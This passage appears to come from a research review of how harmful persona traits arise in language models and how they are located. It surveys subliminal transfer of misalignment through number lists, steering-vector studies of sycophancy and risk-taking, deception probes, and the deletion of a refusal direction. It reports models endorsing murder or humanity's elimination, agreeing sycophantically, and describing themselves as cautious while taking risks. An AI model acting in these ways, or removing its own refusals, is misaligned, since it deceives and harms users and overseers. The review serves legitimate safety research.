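where *z′* is the answer the model would have given by itself. Dropping *z′* leaves *v · a(z)*, which simply measures how strongly the example activates the vector. Ranking documents by activation is thus a rough approximation to influence, but it ignores what the model has already learned. A model that writes convincing villains has little to learn from one more villain, however strongly that text activates the feature.

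The approximation took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, about 20 times faster than the full method, which took 1,170 seconds. Kowal and colleagues tested both methods by removing the highest-scoring examples and fine-tuning again. The approximation did well when the fine-tuning data resembled the test questions, as with harmful opinions, but it sometimes failed completely to find harmful examples that were mathematics problems with wrong solutions.

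*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) checked influence scores in more detail on an instruction-tuned OLMo 3 model. After training on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Each experiment used 12 training runs, so the differences are unlikely to be due to one unusual run.

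All of these examples were bad advice, so their general harmfulness can't explain the differences. The influential examples tended to be more confident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by these qualities had a smaller effect than selecting them by influence. The most influential examples also varied between models. For career and educational advice, the scores from two models sometimes correlated negatively, while scores from repeated runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. A document's effect evidently depends on the model being trained, so a list of harmful documents for one model may not work for another.

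### Searching a million web pages

The preceding experiments concern fine-tuning data, but Vetter and colleagues tried to trace persona features back to pretraining text, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They first fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and trained a comparison model on good answers about the same subject. This let them separate features related to bad behaviour from those related to the subject. The models trained on harmful answers gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time.

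For each model, the researchers chose about 30 features that had changed substantially and whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment. One in five of these made the ordinary model misaligned when used for steering. The strongest, which produced the 62% rate in Gemma 3, normally activates on attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" or uncensored mode. The strongest features in Llama and Qwen reached only 25% and 16%. Features drawn at random from those that had changed most almost never had this effect, with average rates of 0.2% or less in the three models tested.

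Some features that strongly induced misalignment did little to remove it from a misaligned model. Strengthening features that fine-tuning had suppressed sometimes worked better. In Llama, strengthening a feature for the assistant's role reduced misalignment after medical fine-tuning from 23% to under 2%.

The researchers then ran the models on one million web pages from Dolma 3, the public corpus used to train OLMo 3, split equally among 24 topics. For 23 of the features that induced misalignment, they averaged each feature's activation over each page and examined the 1,000 pages with the highest averages.

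Some features responded mostly to villains, often in descriptions of fictional characters on fan sites. Others responded to domination and coercion, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes who presented their violence as self-defence. Features for sarcasm responded to mockery and cynical criticism on almost any topic, especially in blogs and opinion pieces. Features for jailbreaks responded to pages about getting around many kinds of restrictions.

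Pages that strongly activate a harmful feature are therefore not necessarily harmful. For example, a filter based on the coercion features would remove testimony from people who had been abused, and one based on the sarcasm features would remove ordinary political commentary.

### Whether the pages cause misalignment

As a first check, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the top 1,000 pages for each feature. The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases. This is a fairly weak test, since training on text full of villains should make a villain feature more active.

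The more important test was whether the pages could make an assistant misaligned. For three features, the researchers took the top 50,000 pages, filtered them for quality and harmful content, and had a language model write a question that each page might answer. They kept the best 1,000 pairs and prepared two versions. For the human-written version, GPT-4o mini removed web clutter but kept the author's content and tone. For the synthetic version, it used the page only as a source of ideas for a new question and answer. The researchers also prepared both versions from random pages.

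These are the results for Gemma 3 27B with 1,000 examples and the higher of the two learning rates common to all four experiments:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, selected pages | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Human-written, random pages | 1.67% | 37.08% |
| Synthetic, from selected pages | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| Synthetic, from random pages | 3.96% | 8.75% |

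The reformatted human text produced its highest misalignment rate in any model, 4.58%, in the first row. Incoherent answers can't count as misaligned, which lowers that rate somewhat. Among coherent answers only, the rates in the first and third rows are about 7% and 12%, so the synthetic version still produced more misalignment. With human-written text, the selected pages did not consistently produce more misalignment than random ones. In Gemma 2 and Llama, the random pages produced slightly more at these settings.

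With synthetic text, the choice of pages did matter. In the four comparisons across both Gemma models, 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on pairs from selected pages and 2.3% after training on pairs from random pages. However, each rate comes from a single trained model, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the features. A language model had also scored the selected pages for harmful content, which may explain some of the difference, since the random pages apparently weren't filtered this way.

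Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a persona from pretraining to the assistant role instead of teaching the model a new one. On this reading, a page about a villain activates a character the model has already learned, while a villainous answer to a user's question links that character to the Assistant. This would also explain why the persona that Minder and colleagues trained into their models had little effect before post-training.

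Something about machine-written phrasing may instead explain the difference. The researchers know of no case of fine-tuning on human-written text causing emergent misalignment, so format and authorship have always changed together. They could separate the two by paying people to write harmful questions and answers on the same themes.

The rewriting may also have changed what the text endorses. GPT-4o mini had instructions to answer the question directly, keep any dark tone and add no warnings. It could have turned an account of how an abuser behaves into advice on how to control someone, adding harmful recommendations that the original pages lacked. Human raters could check this by judging whether each version recommends harm.

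Even a successful test would not show that these pages taught the models the features. The companies behind the four models haven't published their training data, so Dolma 3 is used as a substitute, and a given page may not have been in the real data. More fundamentally, a new story about a villain, published after training ended, would activate the villain feature just as well. Applying the method to OLMo 3 would solve the first problem, but solving the second would require pretraining models with and without the pages, which Vetter and colleagues could not afford.

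### Traits that pass through numbers

This kind of search also assumes that the text responsible for a trait is related to the trait. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found cases where the text is unrelated, a phenomenon they call subliminal learning.

Researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that was not a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining examples. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Training on numbers from a model without the owl prompt had no comparable effect.

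Misalignment also passed from teacher to student through numbers. The teacher was a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. A student trained on the misaligned teacher's reasoning about school mathematics problems gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, even though the researchers kept only correct solutions that another model judged harmless. Some of the misaligned answers endorsed murder or the elimination of humanity.

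Hidden references to owls or violence can't easily explain these results. A model that read the same examples in its prompt, without training on them, did not acquire the preference, and a model asked to identify the teacher's trait from the data did no better than chance. The effect also largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, except with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights.

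Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then move by a small amount *Δ*. Let *J* describe how the model's outputs on the student's training inputs respond to its weights. The teacher's outputs change by about *JΔ*. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference from those outputs, its weights move in the direction *JᵀJΔ*. The overlap between the two movements is

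*Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²*

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. Unless the overlap is exactly zero, the student also improves at whatever the teacher was trained to do. This argument holds whatever the inputs are about, but it assumes a single small step and access to the teacher's full output probabilities. The experiments used many steps on filtered samples, so the theorem helps explain the result but doesn't predict the size of the effect.

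### The hidden signal as a steering vector

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured how the instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's average activation, and how training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's. The two shifts, each a vector, became closely aligned during training. When the researchers deleted the teacher's vector while the teacher was generating numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the student's shift along the student's own vector removed more than half of the effect.

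Their explanation is that adding a vector to a model's activations has some effects related to the vector's meaning and others that arise by chance from that model's weights. In an invented example, the owl vector makes a model mention owls and also write 7 slightly more often after 3. A filter removes the mentions of owls but leaves the extra 7s. The student can reproduce many such small changes at once by learning to add the same vector, which also gives it the preference for owls. In another model, the owl vector would have different side effects, so the numbers would carry no useful signal.

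How well a trait's vector steers the model also helps to predict whether the trait will transfer. In tests with 16 animals, those with more effective steering vectors were more likely to pass from teacher to student, and the four that steering couldn't induce at all did not transfer. Even random vectors passed to the student, but they brought no recognisable trait with them.

The account is incomplete. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vector did not reproduce the whole effect of training, and the effect was much weaker in Gemma 3 4B. Preferences passed to the student when Blank and colleagues used LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats learning the vector as a noisy inverse problem, in which the student must recover it from faint traces in the text. Errors that are barely detectable in a single training step can then dominate the result,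 which may be why the student needs so many examples.

### Limits on searching by content

If a model acquired a preference for owls in this way, retrieval would probably find pages about owls, although the cause was a file of numbers. Reading the data would not reveal the cause either. Influence functions have a better chance of finding it in principle, because they measure how an example changes the weights, whatever its subject. Blank and colleagues found that the training signal from the teacher's numbers pointed slightly towards the teacher's vector. But they averaged over 1,024 prompts, so their result doesn't show that anyone could identify the individual examples responsible.

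Subliminal learning is unlikely to account for most of what a base model learns about characters, because human authors share no weights with the model, and neither do most of the other models whose text appears on the web. It also doesn't explain the results with synthetic data in the study by Vetter and colleagues very well, since GPT-4o mini wrote the answers and models from other companies learned from them.

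The risk is greater in post-training, where developers often train a model on text from an earlier version of itself. This could be one reason removing examples that display a trait often fails to remove the trait, as Google DeepMind found with Gemini. It may even have contributed to Anthropic's success in teaching Claude ethical reasons, because Claude rewrote the training answers to fit its constitution. Researchers could test this by having an unrelated model rewrite the answers and measuring how much of the benefit remains.

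## Tests of whether a located direction governs behaviour

Researchers can trace a trait back to its training data only if they have found the right representation of the trait. Their usual evidence is steering, but a direction that changes a behaviour when added to the model's activations may play little part in that behaviour when the model runs without steering. Quite different directions may also steer the behaviour just as well.

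### Different vectors with the same effect

In February 2026, Venkatesh and Kurapath gave a mathematical version of this objection in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Suppose an activation has three numbers and the later layers read only the first two. Adding (1, 0, 0) then has exactly the same effect on the output as adding (1, 0, 5), so nobody could tell from the output which vector was added. Yet the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 1/√26, or about 0.2, so someone who compared them would think they represented different things.

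For the general case, let *h* be the activation and *o* the scores (logits) that the model gives to every possible next token. The Jacobian, *J*, is a matrix that describes how much each score changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. For a small push along *v*,

*o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv*

The null space of *J* contains every vector *v₀* for which *Jv₀* = 0. Adding such a vector to *v* makes no difference, because

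*J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv*

Any multiple of *v₀* would also work, so if the null space contains a nonzero vector, infinitely many vectors have the same effect as *v*. In the example, the null space contains every vector of the form (0, 0, *c*).

The proof assumes that the network's functions are smooth almost everywhere, that the prompts vary enough to bring out different levels of the trait, and that steering can affect the output. It also assumes that the null space contains nonzero vectors, which Venkatesh and Kurapath consider likely because large networks seem to use fewer dimensions than they have.

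The result is limited because the formula is a linear approximation at one layer, and its error grows with the square of the steering strength. *J* also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector might affect the later layers in one conversation but not in another. The proof doesn't account for this, because it treats the null space as the same for every prompt.

Extra constraints can also narrow the choice of vector. Among the vectors with the same effect on the linear formula, only one is the shortest, which in the example is (1, 0, 0). Ordinary activations provide another constraint. If the third number never rises above 1 in normal text, a push of 5 along it can't be what the model does by itself. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest other constraints, such as requiring sparse vectors, but did not test whether any of them would single out one vector.

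### Adding random vectors

One study tested whether different vectors can have nearly the same effect on a model's behaviour, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each of five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, it steered the model with a trait vector, then with the same vector plus a random one at right angles to it. Automatic classifiers scored the answers to 100 prompts. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Differences below 0.2 are conventionally considered negligible.

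Venkatesh and Kurapath also extracted a second vector for each trait using principal component analysis. Its cosine similarity to the first ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the resulting scores never differed by much more than a quarter of a standard deviation. This comparison is hard to interpret because it included no unsteered answers, and two vectors that both had very little effect would also produce similar scores.

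Random vectors changed the output scores (logits) much more than they changed the trait scores. Adding a random vector of the same length as the trait vector shifted the logits 85% to 105% as much as the trait vector did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama. The later layers therefore respond to these random vectors, so the vectors are not in the null space.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing the trait vector with a random one shifted the logits further than adding a perpendicular vector did, but replacement also changes the activation more. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 moves the activation by 1, while replacing one vector of length 1 with another at right angles to it moves the activation by √2, or about 1.41. The logit shift from adding should therefore be about 0.71 times the shift from replacing, and in Qwen the measured ratios were 0.67 to 0.73.

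Their estimate that roughly 90% of the activation space is inert has a similar weakness. They measured how much activations varied over 200 prompts, not which directions the later layers use. Activation along a direction could be almost constant in ordinary text and still have a large effect when it changes. They acknowledge that they have not shown that the directions that vary are the same ones the later layers use.

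The experiments therefore support the weaker conclusion that many different vectors can produce the same trait score without producing the same output. This is still a serious problem for research on personas, because most researchers use trait scores to decide whether they have found the right vector.

### Making a model less sycophantic with a sceptic

A study of sycophancy found equally effective vectors that had almost nothing in common. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) built a vector specifically for sycophancy from about 2,000 questions, each with a sycophantic and an honest answer. They compared it with three vectors from the library of roles behind the Assistant Axis: the skeptic, the judge and the devil's advocate. These role vectors were extracted without any examples labelled for sycophancy.

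In each of 300 philosophical questions, the user stated an opinion and the model chose between two answers. The test measured how strongly the model favoured the answer that agreed with the user. On average, the role vectors reduced this preference 68% as much as the purpose-built vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. The role vectors' cosine similarities to the purpose-built vector were all between −0.17 and 0.17.

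The small overlap between the role vectors and the purpose-built direction can't explain these effects. The researchers used the same steering strength for both kinds of vector, so in Qwen a role vector moved the activation only about a tenth as far along that direction as the purpose-built vector did. In Gemma, any overlap pushed slightly towards sycophancy.

A network could behave this way if it combined the two pushes later. Suppose sycophancy falls as *h₁ + h₂* rises. Adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) then reduces sycophancy equally, even though the vectors are at right angles, so neither is the only sycophancy direction. Both act through the same sum, which illustrates why Kelkar and colleagues warn that separate directions don't imply separate mechanisms.

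Some of the 98% for Qwen may come from disturbing the model, whatever the vector's direction. Random vectors of the same length also reduced Qwen's sycophancy, and their effects varied so much that the role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. The 68% for Gemma is more convincing, because random vectors barely affected that model and the role vectors' effects were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average.

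A role's name did not reliably predict what its vector did. Steering towards a peacekeeper or a pacifist did not reliably make the models more sycophantic. Vectors for a scientist and a contrarian reduced sycophancy in both models, but the researchers had to steer towards these roles in Gemma and away from them in Qwen.

### Talking about risk and taking risks

Even a vector that reliably changes how a model describes itself may not change what it does. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) examined this in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two games from psychology. In one, the player decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other, how far to pump up a balloon. In both, going further increases the reward and the risk of losing it. They measured self-report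 with a Big Five personality questionnaire and a questionnaire about risky activities.

The researchers extracted vectors in nine ways, which fall into four groups by the source of their examples. The first group used instructions to take or avoid risks in a particular game. The second used the model's own choices, comparing situations in which it went far with those in which it stopped early. The third used descriptions of a risk-taking person, and the fourth used Big Five profiles typical of such people; these last two groups did not mention either game.

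The table shows each group's median effect, measured in standard deviations of the effects of random vectors. The researchers counted an effect as clear if it exceeded 3.5 standard deviations.

| Source of the vector | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
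| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors made from descriptions and personality profiles had a clear effect in 31 of 40 tests of self-report but in none of the 40 tests of behaviour. Stronger steering didn't change this. These vectors are the ones most like persona vectors, and one of them was made with a version of the standard persona vector method.

Only the vectors from instructions affected both outputs, and much of their effect on behaviour seems to have come from the instructions' wording. One instruction was to "Flip as many cards as possible", so its vector may partly represent large numbers. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve vectors for shortcuts like this, including quantities and answer formats, and removed the parts of the steering vectors that overlapped with them. The instruction vectors then kept 32% of their effect on behaviour, while vectors from the model's own choices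 kept 74%.

The model's own choices do not necessarily reveal a general preference for risk either. The vectors derived from these choices kept only 7% of their effect in the other game. A model presumably turns over more cards when the odds are good, so these vectors may represent favourable odds in one game.

The study also tested whether vectors that affect the same output rely on the same later processing. When the researchers removed one group's directions from another group's steering vector before adding it, about 92% of the vector's effect on behaviour remained. When they deleted those directions from the model's activations at every layer, only 61% of the effect remained for instructions and 40% for the model's own choices. Vectors that are separate at the layer where researchers add them can therefore depend on some of the same directions later. Deleting directions at every layer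 can also impair the model's ability to answer, so these losses may overstate how much the vectors share.

Because the vectors for behaviour and self-report were nearly perpendicular, the researchers could combine them. Adding the two vectors moved behaviour and self-report in the same direction in 91% of cases. Subtracting the self-report vector instead moved behaviour and self-report in opposite directions in 77% of cases, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks. The experiment shows that steering can produce this contradiction, but not how often it occurs without steering.

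Trait vectors sometimes affect choices, as Sun and Zhang's altruism vector did in the Dictator Game. They extracted it from moral dilemmas, where the model was already responding to a choice. This may be why it carried over to the game better than a description of a risk-taker did. The risk study covers only one disposition and measures each choice by the probabilities of single answers, so it doesn't show how a larger model would behave over a long task. It does show that a questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing a model's choices.

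### Truth probes for a scholar in 1500

In the studies above, researchers added directions. Another test is to find a representation that closely tracks a persona's answers, then delete it. Ghosh (2026) did this in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong. When told they were a European scholar living in 1500, models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families affirmed 41% to 89% of a set of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona.

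Linear probes for truth also shifted, rating the same falsehoods as truer. Deleting the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%, though it should have brought back the modern answers if the persona changed them by changing what the model represents as true. For example, if a persona raised the share of falsehoods affirmed from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in its effect would still leave the share at about 57%.

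A probe at the position where the model gives its answer did little better. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Ghosh reports similar results when the models wrote full sentences and when they acquired the persona through fine-tuning.

Ghosh is fairly confident that the effect holds across at least four model families but less certain about the mechanism. Ghosh tested only linear probes, so the model might still rely on a representation of truth that is nonlinear or spread over directions the probes missed. But the result shows that even a correlation of 0.94 is weak evidence of whether a model uses the information the probe detects.

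In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) reached the apparently different conclusion that role-play hardly affects what a model represents as true. They studied 15 characters from the past, including Darwin, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. They scaled their probe so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one 1. Fine-tuning the model to play a character raised the scores of that character's false beliefs by only 0.05. In emergently misaligned models, the scores of false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

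The two studies' findings are more alike than their titles suggest. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that falsehoods a character would have believed scored higher on the probe than similar ones the character would have rejected. This held for all 15 characters when a prompt set the role. The persona affects the probe's readings, but not enough for the falsehoods to score like ordinary truths.

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested how firmly the models held these beliefs. They had each model state a falsehood, then told it that many experts disagree. The model fine-tuned on a character's answers kept to its claim 14% of the time, and the misaligned model did so 56% of the time. With a longer form of character training, the rate was 62%, even though that training raised the probe's score by only 0.12. The misaligned model was challenged on different statements, so the comparison is loose,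 but it again suggests that a probe's score can poorly predict what a model will do.

A model's representation of a trait can depend on the persona it is playing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that vectors for traits such as assertiveness changed with the character the model was playing during extraction. These changes corresponded to differences in how well probes and steering worked. Similarly, a preference probe trained on the Assistant only weakly predicted an evil persona's preferences. A probe for monitoring an assistant could therefore become less accurate when the model stops behaving like the Assistant.

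### Traits that the standard method misses

Failing to find a direction is not good evidence that the model lacks one. The standard method could not find an evil vector in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the necessary examples, so Zeng and colleagues took one from a fine-tuned version of the model. This vector worked in the original model, although some refusals still appeared in its written reasoning.

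This doesn't show that the model already used that direction, but it means some traits that seem absent may only be hard to elicit. Zeng and colleagues also describe their division into natural, steerable and intractable traits as coarse. A different prompt, layer or scoring method might have moved some traits to another category.

### Which controls would be enough

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) make a wider criticism of research that describes AI failures in human terms, such as deception or self-preservation. In *Position*, a paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, they argue that many such studies claim more than their evidence supports. They distinguish between evidence of a model's behaviour, evidence of its harmful effects, and evidence of its causes. A claim about an internal mechanism needs evidence of causes, which requires both interventions and tests of other explanations.

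In one experiment on emergent misalignment, different judge models scored the same answers under slightly different rules for what counted as misaligned, and the measured rate varied from 3.7% to 12.9%. This makes it risky to compare rates between papers, including many of those on toxic personas. Comparisons within a study are safer, because the same judge scores the models before and after fine-tuning.

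Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences, after which 5.9% of its coherent answers were misaligned. They treat this rate as a baseline for unusual but harmless data, which the rate from harmful data should have to exceed. But if the model infers ill intent from the odd tastes, as Tan and colleagues suggest, the baseline includes some of the effect it is meant to rule out. Training on equally unusual text that gives no evidence of its author's character would be a better control.

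Their third experiment tested two existing probes for deception on honest text that resembles deception. The probes often raised false alarms when a model was openly sarcastic, gave wrong answers as part of a game, or translated someone else's lie. A probe or vector for evil needs the same kind of test. Its score should stay low when a model translates a villain's speech or summarises a trial for war crimes, and rise when the model gives cruel advice in polite language.

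Researchers have already run some of these tests on the toxic persona. Wang and colleagues both strengthened and suppressed the toxic persona feature, and Vetter and colleagues compared similar features with random ones. Their results are good evidence that such features can cause misalignment, but not that any one of them is the only cause.

Gupta and colleagues want different standards for different studies. They accept that behavioural evidence alone can justify monitoring a model or investigating further, especially when waiting could be dangerous. They also note that the best vector for predicting a behaviour may not be the best one for steering it. A persona vector could therefore be a useful warning sign even if the model never relies on it, as long as it still predicts the behaviour on new subjects and under other personas. But a developer who wants to remove a disposition by deleting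 its direction needs to know that the model depends on that direction.

Their example of good causal evidence is a 2024 study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues. Deleting a single direction made several open models stop refusing harmful requests, while their scores on general tests stayed close to normal. The scores matter because a badly damaged model might also stop refusing. But refusal may be unusually easy to locate, since similar deletions barely changed Gemma's choices between tasks or the scholar's false answers. To change dispositions like these, researchers may have to remove many directions together, and the more they remove, the harder it is to rule out general damage.
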